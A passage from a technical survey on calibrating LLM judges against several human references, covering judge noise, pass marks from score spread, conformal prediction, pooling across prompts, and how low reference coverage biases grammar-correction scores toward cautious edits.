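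Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, found the same pattern in teaching materials. They compared the output of six models with 1,477 maths problems from a curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on students' essays. They removed unacceptable texts first, since nonsense can look diverse. Average embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher among the models' maths problems than among the human ones, and 27% to 50% higher among their comments. Masking quotations and suggested wording in the comments widened the gap for comments to between 48% and 59%, so some of the models' apparent variety came from the essays they quoted. The maths result may overstate the difference because the human problems came from separate lessons within a unit, while the models got the same summary of the whole unit each time.

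*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 20 leading models were much less diverse than human writers, and that larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. *SlopBench* (2026) measures variety within a text, and every model it covers used a more varied vocabulary than the matching human texts in every domain. This need not contradict *NoveltyBench*, because a model that wrote the same richly worded email every time would score well on *SlopBench*'s measure and have no spread.

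Training on human preferences is the most likely reason for the change since GPT-2. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests, a model without that training produced noticeably more varied text when sampled more randomly, but later versions of the same model did not. None of these studies measures replies in conversation, where the older models varied too much. For stories and teaching materials, though, a set of references written by one current model would probably understate the spread and make a judge too strict.

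### What can cause a high spread

If an evaluator's five human references differ a lot, the task may be open-ended. There are three other common causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge | Score the same references several times | One reference's scores vary about as much as scores for different references |
| Flawed reference | Recompute the spread without each reference in turn, and have people check each one without seeing its score | One reference causes most of the spread, and people reject it |
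| Different readings of the prompt | Ask the writers what they thought the prompt wanted, then clarify it and collect new answers | Answers agree within each reading, and the spread falls after the clarification |
| Open task | Have a second group answer the clarified prompt | People accept the references, and the new answers differ about as much |

It makes sense to start with the judge, because scoring the references again needs no new people.

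An outlying score doesn't prove that a reference is flawed. If the invitation to dance is accepted in four references and refused in a fifth, the fifth will be an outlier too, even though it is the most important one for calibrating the judge. Someone has to read the outlying reference and decide whether it answers the prompt.

Differences in how writers read a prompt are easy to mistake for openness in the task. Given "Write a message about Friday's meeting", one person may write an invitation and another an apology for missing it. If the requester would be happy with either, the task is open and both references should stay. If the requester wanted an invitation, the prompt is too vague, and a judge that learned from both references would wrongly accept apologies.

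Several causes can occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. A noisy judge may also be scoring a flawed reference.

### Separating judge noise from real differences

A language-model judge can give the same text a different score each time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that even the steadiest of its 12 judges gave a response its most frequent score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in only 40% to 50%. This noise makes references look more different than they are, but an evaluator can estimate and subtract it.

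In the following invented example, a judge scores five references out of 10, each against the other four, and repeats this three times.

| Reference | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8.67 | 1.33 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.67 | 0.33 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7.67 | 1.33 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.67 | 0.33 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

The variance of the five averages is 2.3, and the variance between runs is about 0.9 on average. Suppose each score is the reference's usual score plus a random error. Averaging three independent errors divides their variance by three, so

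$$\text{variance of averages} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{references}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{3},$$

and therefore

$$\sigma^2_{\text{references}} \approx 2.3 - \frac{0.9}{3} = 2.0.$$

Most of the variance comes from the references, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With only one run, the variance would have been 2.7 or 3.7, depending on the run, and we could not have told from the scores how much of it was noise. For this reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses a more elaborate version of this model to compare AI systems, has judges score everything three times. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the sensible estimate is zero.

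The example also illustrates the check for a flawed reference. Without E, the same calculation gives about 0.4 instead of 2.0, so E accounts for most of the spread and someone should read it to see whether it is flawed. A full check would have the judge rescore the other references, because E was one of the references they were scored against.

More runs reduce the noise, but they can't make up for having only five references. If the five averages were independent and followed a bell curve, a 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.9 to 4.4 points. They aren't independent, so even this wide interval is only a rough guide. The estimate of 2.0 is good enough to tell noise from real differences here, but too uncertain to set a pass mark without evidence from other prompts.

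Repeated runs also don't reveal errors that the judge makes every time. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) points out that rerunning a judge with the same instructions measures only the randomness in its sampling. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. The model credited 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present, and its mistakes clustered on certain questions. If a judge repeatedly overrated one reference, the calculation above would count the error as a real difference between references.

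The wording of the instructions and the choice of judge can affect results more than sampling does. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict, and an equivalent rewording of the instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that the standard deviation of scores was two to four times as large across three judges as across repeated runs of one judge.

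An evaluator can catch some of this by wording the instructions differently in each run. The evaluator should first subtract each run's average score, because a wording that raises every score by a point doesn't make the references differ more from one another. The remaining variation between runs then includes the judge's sensitivity to wording as well as its randomness. A second judge model would help reveal a preference that the first one has under every wording.

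### Why low spread is ambiguous

Five references may get nearly the same score because the task is constrained, because the writers are alike, or because the judge gives everything the same mark. A strict judge is right only if the task is constrained.

The third possibility is common. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 12 judges rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale. GPT-4 had preferred one response in every pair, but InternLM2.5 20B gave both the same score in 69% of pairs, and Llama 3 70B did in about 42%. To test whether a judge has this problem, an evaluator can mix in deliberately bad answers, like the invalid replies in DailyDialog++. If "Push up the window" also gets an 8 as a reply about push-ups, the judge can't tell good answers from bad, so the evaluator can't conclude anything from its low spread.

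Low spread can also make a good judge look unreliable. Reliability statistics usually compare the real differences among texts with the total variation, so they fall when the texts are equally good. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu got reliabilities from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. The variance between runs, 0.9 in the example above, is a better measure of noise because it doesn't depend on how different the references are.

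The spread in scores can be low even when the texts are very different. A language-model judge that grades quality should give five excellent but completely different stories the same high mark. In that case, low spread is a sign that the judge is working well, and strictly requiring the texts to be similar would be a mistake. Pairwise distances in meaning can reveal such cases because they will be large, so an evaluator who uses a language model as the judge should look at both the distances and the spread in scores.

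If the judge rejects bad answers and the references really are similar, the similarity could come from the task or from the choice of writers. For example, five members of a dance class would probably all accept an invitation to dance, but other people might decline. To tell which explanation is right, one can ask people of a different age, occupation or country and compare distances between the groups with distances within them. If the new answers are as close to the old ones as the old ones are to each other, the task probably limits how people answer. If they are further away, the first group was too narrow, and its low spread would have made the judge reject valid answers from people outside it.

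## Turning the spread into a tolerance

The clearest precedent for judging a model against the scores people get comes from grammar correction. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native English speakers correct the same 50 essays by students in Singapore. For one sentence, beginning "To put it in the nutshell", all ten corrections differed. Most annotators changed "the nutshell" to "a nutshell", one wrote "In summary", and one left the phrase alone. They also disagreed about whether and how to fix "genetic testing result". A poster by Bryant and Ng shows another sentence for which ten people produced nine different versions.

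### Dividing by the human score

A correction consists of edits, such as changing "the" to "a". Here precision $P$ and recall $R$ compare edits instead of words, and the field usually combines them as

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R},$$

which gives precision more weight, because a tool that makes wrong corrections is worse than one that misses a few errors. With several references, the scoring program takes the best match for each sentence.

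Bryant and Ng scored each annotator against every possible set of the other annotators. They also scored the three best systems from a 2014 competition this way, then divided each system's average score by the human average for the same number of references. The table shows the results for the winning system, with scores out of 100.

| References | Human score | Best system's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
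| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

A competent person scores only 45.9 against one colleague and 72.6 against nine, so it makes little sense to expect 100 from a machine. Dividing the system's score by the human score takes this into account, but the ratio still depends on the number of references. It rose from 61% with one reference to 74% with nine, although the system had not changed. The gap between human and system widened slightly, from 17.7 points to 19.1, but became a smaller share of the higher human score. Bryant and Ng's conclusion that the system performs about 73% as reliably as a human therefore holds only for nine references, and only if a ratio of $F_{0.5}$ scores is a good measure of reliability.

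The human and the system must be scored against the same number of references. If we scored the system against nine and the human against one, the ratio would be 116%, and the system would appear better than people. Leave-one-out scoring makes a smaller version of this mistake easy. With five references, each person is compared with the other four, but the system can be compared with all five. Using Bryant and Ng's averages, the ratio would then be 74% instead of the correct 71%. An evaluator can avoid this by also leaving out each reference in turn when scoring the system, then averaging the results.

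The human score is an average, so some annotators exceed it and a system could too, although Bryant and Ng call it an upper bound. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the human baseline on GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, had fallen to 23rd place on the leaderboard. A ratio above 100% would mean that a model's answers resemble the references more than a typical person's answers do, but not necessarily that they are better. For example, Thennal D K and Hatzel's models wrote stories near the middle of the human range, which a score that rewards resemblance would favor. Dividing by the human score also cannot supply the valid corrections that no annotator wrote.

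Human scores also depend on the kind of error. When scored against nine references, people got just under 90 on noun number and subject–verb agreement, where the fix usually adds or removes an "s", but much lower on word choice and word order. A single ratio for the whole test set would hide this difference. A system that scored 70 on both noun number and word choice would be well below people on the first and probably above them on the second.

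### A pass mark for each prompt

A ratio describes a system's average over many sentences, but a pass/fail judge must assess a single answer. Researchers often use a fixed pass mark for this. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) mentions two from earlier work on question answering: a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, and a rating above 70 out of 100 from a language model comparing the answer with the reference. It adds that suitable thresholds may vary by model and dataset. For open-ended text, they should also vary by prompt.

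A pass mark set as a percentage of the mean human score on a prompt depends on how the scale is numbered. For example, if the pass mark is 80% of the mean and the mean is 6.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, the pass mark is 5.1 and a candidate at 5.2 passes. Numbering the same ten grades from 0 to 9 lowers the mean to 5.4 and the pass mark to 4.3, so the same candidate, now at 4.2, fails. A percentage makes sense for $F_{0.5}$, where zero means that no edits match, but not for most ratings.

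The standard deviation avoids this problem and uses the spread directly. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the leave-one-out scores for a prompt and $s$ is their standard deviation, the pass mark is

$$t = \bar{x} - k s,$$

where $k$ is a number that the evaluator chooses. The following example is constructed, and uses $k = 1.5$ with a judge that scores out of 10.

| Prompt | Leave-one-out scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Pass mark | Candidate at 5.5 |
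|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 | 6.4 | 1.52 | 4.1 | passes |
| B | 9, 9, 8, 9, 8 | 8.6 | 0.55 | 7.8 | fails |
| A without its weakest reference | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.0 | 0.82 | 5.8 | fails |

This is the behaviour we wanted, at least in the first two rows. This judge gives people's answers to A varied scores, so a 5.5 is unremarkable there, but on B it is far below the score of any human answer.

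The third row shows how fragile the rule is. Removing the reference that scored 4, with the other scores held fixed for simplicity, raises the pass mark by 1.7 points and reverses the verdict. A low score has this much influence because it lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation. Someone therefore has to read that reference, because keeping a bad answer would make the judge too lax and removing a good but unusual one would make it too strict. The pass mark of 4.1 would reject the reference whether it is good or bad.

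Using the median instead of the mean, and the median distance from the median instead of the standard deviation, is a common remedy for outliers, but it doesn't work well with five scores. On prompt B, the median is 9 and three of the five scores equal it, so the median distance is 0 and the pass mark is 9. The judge would reject two of the five references it was calibrated on.

The choice of $k$ should also account for the small number of references. If valid answers' scores follow a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, a pass mark 1.5 standard deviations below the mean rejects 6.7% of them. If the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only five independent scores, it rejects about 12% on average. Lowering that to 5% would require a $k$ of about 2.3, which gives pass marks of 7.3 for B and 2.9 for A, so almost anything would pass on A. These figures are rough because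 leave-one-out scores aren't independent.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve either. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calibrated detectors of AI-written text on human writing, aiming to wrongly flag 5% of human texts. For one detector, Binoculars, the scores of human texts were skewed, and a threshold based on a fitted bell curve flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of them. If a judge gives most references an 8 or 9 and a few a 4, its scores have a long tail on the side where it rejects answers, so a bell curve would probably make it reject too many.

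An evaluator who uses the standard deviation anyway should set a minimum tolerance. If all five references get a 9, $s$ is zero, and the judge will fail any valid answer that gets an 8. The minimum should be at least as large as the judge's own variation between runs. The pass mark should also have a lower limit, because widely spread references can put it below the scores of bad answers. The four references for the emergency call have best-match scores of 0.29, 0.29, 0.75 and 0.75, so the pass mark is 0.12, and "When was this song released?" passes with 0.67.

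### Ranking the candidate among the references

Using ranks avoids any assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The method pools the candidate with its $n$ references, scores each of the $n+1$ texts against the other $n$, and ranks them by score. If the candidate is a valid answer of the same kind as the references, it should be no more likely to rank last than any of them.

This is an application of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use ranks to control error rates. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, give the general formula. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the references' scores and $S_{n+1}$ is the candidate's, the candidate's p-value is

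$$p = \frac{\text{number of the } n+1 \text{ scores that are at most } S_{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

The judge fails the candidate if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-rejection rate that the evaluator will accept. A valid candidate is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so the chance that $p \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Ties make $p$ larger, so they can only make the judge more lenient. Each text is also compared with the same number of others, as in Bryant and Ng.

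Suppose we add the candidate, which scored 5.5, to the five references for prompt A, and the references' scores don't change. It ranks second from last, so $p = 2/6 = 0.33$. On prompt B it ranks last, so $p = 1/6 = 0.17$, the smallest value possible with five references. There the candidate is 2.5 points below the worst human answer, but a judge that allows only 5% false rejections would have to pass it, even if it had scored 1 out of 10.

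In general the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$:

| References for the prompt | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

A 5% false-rejection rate therefore requires 19 references per prompt, and even then the judge can reject only a candidate that scores below all of them. (Dunn and colleagues keep a candidate whose p-value is exactly 0.05, so their rule requires 20.) At the $0.36 that Qin and colleagues paid for each rewritten ending, 19 references would cost $6.84 per prompt. With the five references in DailyDialog++, an evaluator can guarantee only that the judge will reject at most 17% of valid answers.

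The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ texts was equally likely. This holds if the references and the candidate are independent answers from the same population of writers. It fails if one person wrote all the references, because a second person's answer will tend to differ from them more than they differ from each other. It also fails if the evaluator discards low-scoring references, because the remaining ones will be more alike than new answers are. It is safer to discard references that people reject without seeing the scores. The guarantee then covers new answers that would pass the same check.

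The larger difficulty is that the candidate usually comes from a model, while the 5% limit applies to new human answers. A model's valid answers may be longer or more formal than people's, and therefore score lower against them and fail more often. Conformal methods fit the detection of AI-written text better, because a detector is meant to tell whether a person wrote the text. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) calibrates a detector on human texts so that it wrongly flags at most a chosen share of future human texts. A judge of quality should assess whether an answer is valid, whoever wrote it. The limit is still useful, because a judge that rejects 20% of people's answers is clearly too strict, but only human verdicts on the model's own answers can show how often the judge wrongly rejects those.

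### Pooling across prompts

Few evaluators will collect 19 references for each prompt, but many could collect five for each of a hundred prompts. They can then measure how low a human answer's leave-one-out score usually goes across all the prompts, and use that to judge answers to a new prompt.

Five hundred scores from 100 prompts are not 500 independent observations, since answers to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, deal with this type of data. They assume that the groups (here, prompts) are exchangeable with one another, and that the observations within each group (here, answers) are too. Translated to this problem, with $K$ prompts and $n_k$ references for prompt $k$, the pass mark $T$ is the highest one for which

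$$\frac{1}{K+1}\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{number of prompt } k\text{'s scores below } T}{n_k}\right) \le \alpha.$$

Each prompt counts equally, however many references it has. The extra 1 is a safety margin that counts the new prompt's answer as a certain failure. With 100 prompts, five references each and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 20 of the 500 scores may be below the pass mark, so the pass mark is the 21st lowest score. If there are no ties, the expected false-rejection rate is then between 3% and 5%.

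The number of prompts, $K$, now limits how low the rate can be. The left-hand side can't be smaller than $1/(K+1)$, so a 5% rate needs at least 19 prompts, even if each has 50 references. One hundred prompts with five references each require 500 texts, compared with 1,900 for ranking within each prompt.

The safety margin matters when there are few prompts. Lee, Barber and Willett simulated ten calibration groups of two observations each, with a target of 80%. Simple pooling without the margin accepted only 76.6% of new observations, while their method accepted 85.5%. With 50 groups of five, the figures were 79.5% and 81.3%, so the choice made little difference.

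#### An average over prompts

Pooling limits failures to at most 5% of valid human answers on average over prompts, but the rate for a particular prompt can be higher. If half the prompts in a test set have the scores of prompt A above and half have those of prompt B, a pooled pass mark of 6 rejects 10% of the references overall, but 20% of those for prompts like A and none for prompts like B. The mark is also too low for prompts like B, where a candidate scoring 6.5 would pass despite being 1.5 points below the worst human answer.

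Janga and Zhan found this kind of imbalance in real data. They pooled human texts from Wikipedia, a news collection and product reviews to set a threshold for 50-token passages, with a target of 5% false positives. One detector then wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of the news.

If the average rate is at most 5%, Markov's inequality implies that no more than half of the prompts can have a rate above 10%, and no more than a quarter can have one above 20%. These limits aren't very reassuring. A second method by Lee, Barber and Willett reduces them to a quarter and a sixteenth. It counts how often two observations from the same group both fall on the wrong side of the threshold, which happens more when failures are concentrated in a few groups. For a 5% target, it would need at least 399 prompts. It also assumes that observations within each group are independent,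 so the stronger limits would hold only approximately for leave-one-out scores, which share references.

#### Adjusting for each prompt's spread

Dividing each error by an estimate of the local spread before pooling can make the error rates more even across inputs. Lee, Barber and Willett simulated data in which some inputs had much noisier outcomes than others, with a target error rate of 20%. The average error rate was about 20% with or without this division. But their reported figures imply that the error rate for individual inputs had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points without it and about 5 with it.

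This suggests a way to combine pooling with the formula $t = \bar{x} - ks$. The references for each prompt supply $\bar{x}$ and $s$, and pooling supplies $k$, which would otherwise be a guess. The following procedure is constructed from these parts, and nobody appears to have tested it on a judge:

1. Collect five references for each of at least 19 prompts, and preferably several hundred. Score each reference against the other four.
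2. Subtract from each score the mean of the other four scores for that prompt, and divide by their standard deviation plus a small constant.
3. Pool the results and use the inequality above to find the pass mark, which will usually be a negative number, $-k$.
4. For a new prompt with five references, drop one at random and put the candidate in its place. Score and adjust the candidate in the same way, and pass it if the result is at least $-k$.

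The small constant prevents division by zero when all four references get the same score. Dropping a reference discards some data, but it ensures that the candidate is compared with four texts, as each reference was during calibration. Collecting a sixth reference for each calibration prompt would make dropping one unnecessary. A standard deviation from four scores is very uncertain, so the improvement will probably be smaller than in the simulation, which had a much better estimate of the spread.

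An evaluator can also calibrate each kind of prompt separately. Janga and Zhan did this for passages of different lengths. When they set a threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, the Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 29.4% of human texts, while another detector flagged 1.0%. With a separate threshold for each length, the average share of human texts wrongly flagged, over 300 random splits of the data, was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector and length. For a judge, the categories might be stories, advice and conversation. Each category needs enough prompts, and differences within a category remain, as they did between Wikipedia and news passages of the same length.

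The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the evaluator might have collected, and the actual set may do worse than average. Janga and Zhan measured this variation by drawing 1,000 calibration sets of each of several sizes. The table gives the range that contained 95% of the resulting false-positive rates for one detector, with a target of 5%.

| Human texts used for calibration | False-positive rate |
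|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% to 10.1% |
| 100 | 1.9% to 9.8% |
| 500 | 3.7% to 7.6% |
| 1,500 | 4.3% to 6.0% |

Nineteen prompts are therefore enough to satisfy the theorem but too few to set a dependable pass mark. Since answers to the same prompt are related, 100 prompts with five references each will give more information than 100 independent texts but less than 500.

None of this limits false acceptances. With its false-positive rate held near 5%, Binoculars detected only 10.5% of ten-token AI-written passages and 59% of 200-token ones.

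### Conformal methods for language-model judges

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply conformal prediction to language-model judges, but they calibrate on human judgments of answers rather than on answers written by several people.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, give each of a judge's ratings an interval that should contain the human rating with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, they compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on a calibration set and find a distance that covers 90% of the errors, with a small correction for the size of the set. The interval for a new answer is the judge's rating plus or minus that distance. A pass/fail judge could pass an answer only if the whole interval is above the pass mark, and send it to a person if the interval includes the mark.

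The intervals were often too wide for this. When GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale, one of the more reliable methods covered the human rating 93% of the time, but its intervals averaged 2.9 points wide. On four sets of reasoning problems they averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points, and the whole scale spans only 4. Another method gave narrower intervals on those problems but covered just 69% to 79% of the human ratings. These are averages over 30 random splits, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low coverage, and that method evidently didn't meet the theorem's conditions. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) averages the intervals of three judges, weighted by their past reliability, and then recalibrates the result on separate data. The recalibration is necessary because an average of valid intervals may not be valid.

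Other methods let the judge abstain. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a judge choose the better of two answers shown in both orders, averages its probabilities, and accepts the verdict only if the judge is confident enough. It sets the threshold on examples with known human preferences. For a target error rate $\alpha$, each correct verdict above the threshold adds $\alpha$ to a running total, each wrong one subtracts $1 - \alpha$, and the total must be at least 1. With a 10% target, this takes ten correct verdicts if there are no mistakes, or 19 correct verdicts if there is one mistake. Across the paper's benchmarks, the error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9%.

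*Trust or Escalate* (2025) addresses unlucky calibration sets with a stronger guarantee, that the threshold meets the target for most calibration sets instead of on average over them. When the judge isn't confident, a more expensive model takes over, and if no model is confident, the method gives no verdict. On pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, while a simple confidence cutoff met it in 42%. But the method gave a verdict on only 56% of the pairs. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses several judges to compare replies in conversation, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two candidates.

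These methods estimate how far to trust a judge's verdict, which is different from how much valid answers vary.

The closest published relative of a tolerance based on several references is the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time, and scores both that person and the model against the remaining annotators. The annotations can be free text such as translations, in which case the score is the average similarity to the others' texts. For each annotator $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats annotator $j$ if a statistical test supports

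$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon,$$

and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The test measures the model's performance over all the items together, so it needs only three annotators and 50 to 100 items, but it can't show whether a particular answer is acceptable. It compares the model with a person on the same item each time, so it doesn't matter if some items get higher scores than others. The evaluator chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance to reflect the money and effort saved by not hiring people, so it stays the same however much the annotators' texts differ.

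## Valid answers that no reference covers

A pass mark based on several references can reflect only the answers that people happened to write. *Coverage* measures how much those answers represent. Let $D$ be the distribution of valid answers that people would give to a prompt, and $Y$ the set of references. Coverage is

$$P_{y \sim D}(y \in Y),$$

the probability that a fresh valid answer is already among the references. Suppose 30% of people would answer the invitation to dance with "Yes, I'd love to", 10% with "Sure", and everyone else in some other way. A reference set with just those two replies has a coverage of 0.4.

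### A thousand corrections of one sentence

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, define coverage this way and estimate it for grammar correction. They took 52 sentences of up to 15 words from students' essays and had American crowdworkers write 50 corrections of each, changing only what was necessary. Because 50 corrections wouldn't include all the rarer ones, they extrapolated with an algorithm first developed to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered. They estimated an average of 1,351 corrections per sentence. About 74 of these had a frequency of at least 0.1%, and together they accounted for 75% of the probability.

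The table splits the corrections by frequency. The last column is a rough calculation that treats all the corrections in a row as equally common.

| Share of people who would write the correction | Corrections per sentence | Combined probability | Chance that 20 references include a given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 1.4 | 37% | over 99% |
| 1% to 10% | 7.4 | 21% | 44% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 66 | 17% | 5% |
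| under 0.1% | 1,277 | 25% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives a coverage of 0.47 for 20 references, close to the value of about 0.5 in Choshen and Abend's simulation. The same calculation gives only 0.61 for 100 references, because most new references either repeat a common correction or add one that hardly anyone else would write.

The rare corrections might be careless work, so Choshen and Abend had three annotators judge whether corrections were valid. A correction's frequency made little difference to their judgments, and they accepted even the rarest ones 78% of the time. If that rate holds for the whole tail of rare corrections, about a thousand valid corrections per sentence remain.

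The total is an extrapolation and could be well off, but the long tail is visible in the raw data. One of the most varied sentences was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." Its 50 corrections include 44 different sentences, and 40 of those occur only once. (Not all are right. One reads "may have be prone to having such diseases".)

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of answers that occur only once to estimate what the references miss. If $n_1$ of $n$ references match no other reference, the probability that the next person's answer will be new is about $n_1/n$. Here it is 40/50, so the 50 references cover about a fifth of what people would write for this sentence.

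References cover even fewer of the valid answers in text simplification than in correction. Choshen and Abend collected 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences and estimated that each sentence has 2,636 on average. Simplifications with a frequency of at least 1% accounted for only 14% of the probability, compared with 58% for corrections. For one sentence, 70 of the 100 simplifications collected occurred only once, and for another, 126 of 150 did. The next person's simplification would therefore be new about 70% of the time for the first sentence and 84% for the second.

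People rarely write the same words in longer or more open text, so an evaluator has to count matching aims instead. Of the four replies to the emergency call used earlier, two ask about injuries, one about the time and one about theft. Two of the four have an aim that no other reply shares, so the probability that the next reply would have a new aim is about 0.5. An estimate from four replies is nearly useless for a single prompt, but the average over a hundred prompts would be informative. The only extra work is labelling the references by aim.

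### Why a constant correction fails

Choshen and Abend imagine a perfect corrector, which always makes a valid correction and chooses among the valid ones as people do, to measure how much low coverage distorts scores. When a correction must match a reference exactly, the corrector's expected score equals the coverage, which is about 0.5 with 20 references. With two references, the corrector's $F_{0.5}$ is only 0.42.

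Dividing every score by the human score, as Bryant and Ng do, would raise the perfect corrector to 100%. But this is fair to other systems only if low coverage reduces all scores by the same proportion. Choshen and Abend point out that two systems from 2016 scored above the perfect corrector's 0.42, so dividing would put them above 100%. The systems scored this high by making few, safe changes. An annotator changed exactly six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences.

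The comparison with the perfect corrector is unreliable, because the corrector's 0.42 comes from crowdworkers' corrections of short sentences, while the systems' scores come from the official references for whole essays. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 0.567 with two references, and it is unclear whether either system would have beaten them.

Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, provide better evidence that the bias isn't constant. A correction system ranks its possible outputs, and people normally use only the first. Rozovskaya and Roth took 100 sentences from each of two English and two Russian datasets and had annotators make minimal corrections to the outputs ranked first, second, fifth and tenth. Each corrected output served as a reference for the output it came from. The table shows $F_{0.5}$ scores (out of 100) for one of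 the English datasets.

| Rank of output | Changes proposed | Score against the original reference | Score against the corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 58.4 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 180 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 40.3 | 76.4 |
| 10 | 220 | 34.9 | 71.3 |

Scoring against the original reference underestimates the first output's score by about a quarter and the tenth's by about half, so no single factor can correct both. In one example, a student writes that "the actors had a great performance", and the reference changes "had" to "gave". The first output only deletes "a", which leaves a phrase that still needs fixing. The tenth has "the actors performed very well", which needs no further correction but doesn't match the reference.

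A reference made from the output is bound to inflate its score, and an annotator who starts from a fluent output may overlook some of its errors. On one of the Russian datasets, the gain was only 5 points for the first output but 21 for the tenth. But annotators checked all four outputs in the same way, so inflation alone doesn't easily explain why the bolder ones gained more.

### The incentive to make safe changes

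Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong. Let $p_{\text{detect}}$ be the probability that it is wrong, $p_{\text{correct}}$ the probability that the system's best correction is valid, and $p_{\text{coverage}}$ the probability that a valid correction is among the references. If the system leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit only if the phrase was right, which has a probability of $1 - p_{\text{detect}}$. If it makes the correction, it gets credit only if the correction is both valid and covered. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays when

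$$p_{\text{correct}} \times p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}.$$

If a system has $p_{\text{correct}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{detect}} = 0.8$, and the references have a coverage of 0.3, correcting earns credit with a probability of 0.18 and doing nothing with a probability of 0.20. The system therefore scores best by doing nothing, even though correcting would give the student valid text 60% of the time instead of 20%. With a coverage of 0.5, correcting earns credit with a probability of 0.30, so the scoring favors it. The break-even coverage is $0.2/0.6$, or one third.

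Measures such as $F_{0.5}$ make the problem worse because they punish a wrong change more than a missed error. If each correction that earns no credit also costs $\alpha$ times the reward for a good one, the condition becomes

$$p_{\text{correct}}\,p_{\text{coverage}} - \alpha\,(1 - p_{\text{correct}}\,p_{\text{coverage}}) < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the system in the example needs a coverage of 0.78 for correcting to improve its score. The extra penalty makes sense for wrong suggestions, but it also applies to valid ones that no annotator made.

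If this incentive shapes systems, they should make the fewest corrections, relative to annotators, where many corrections are valid. The systems in the 2014 competition fit this pattern. They changed noun number 96% as often as the annotators did, but verb choice, which has more valid corrections, only 15% as often. This isn't conclusive, because choosing a better verb is also harder than adding an "s". Choshen and Abend therefore ran a test that holds the system fixed. They took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from one system and picked whichever scored best against the references. As they added references, up to ten, the selected corrections changed more words. With a simplification system, the number of sentences left unchanged fell from 50 with one reference to 29 with eight.

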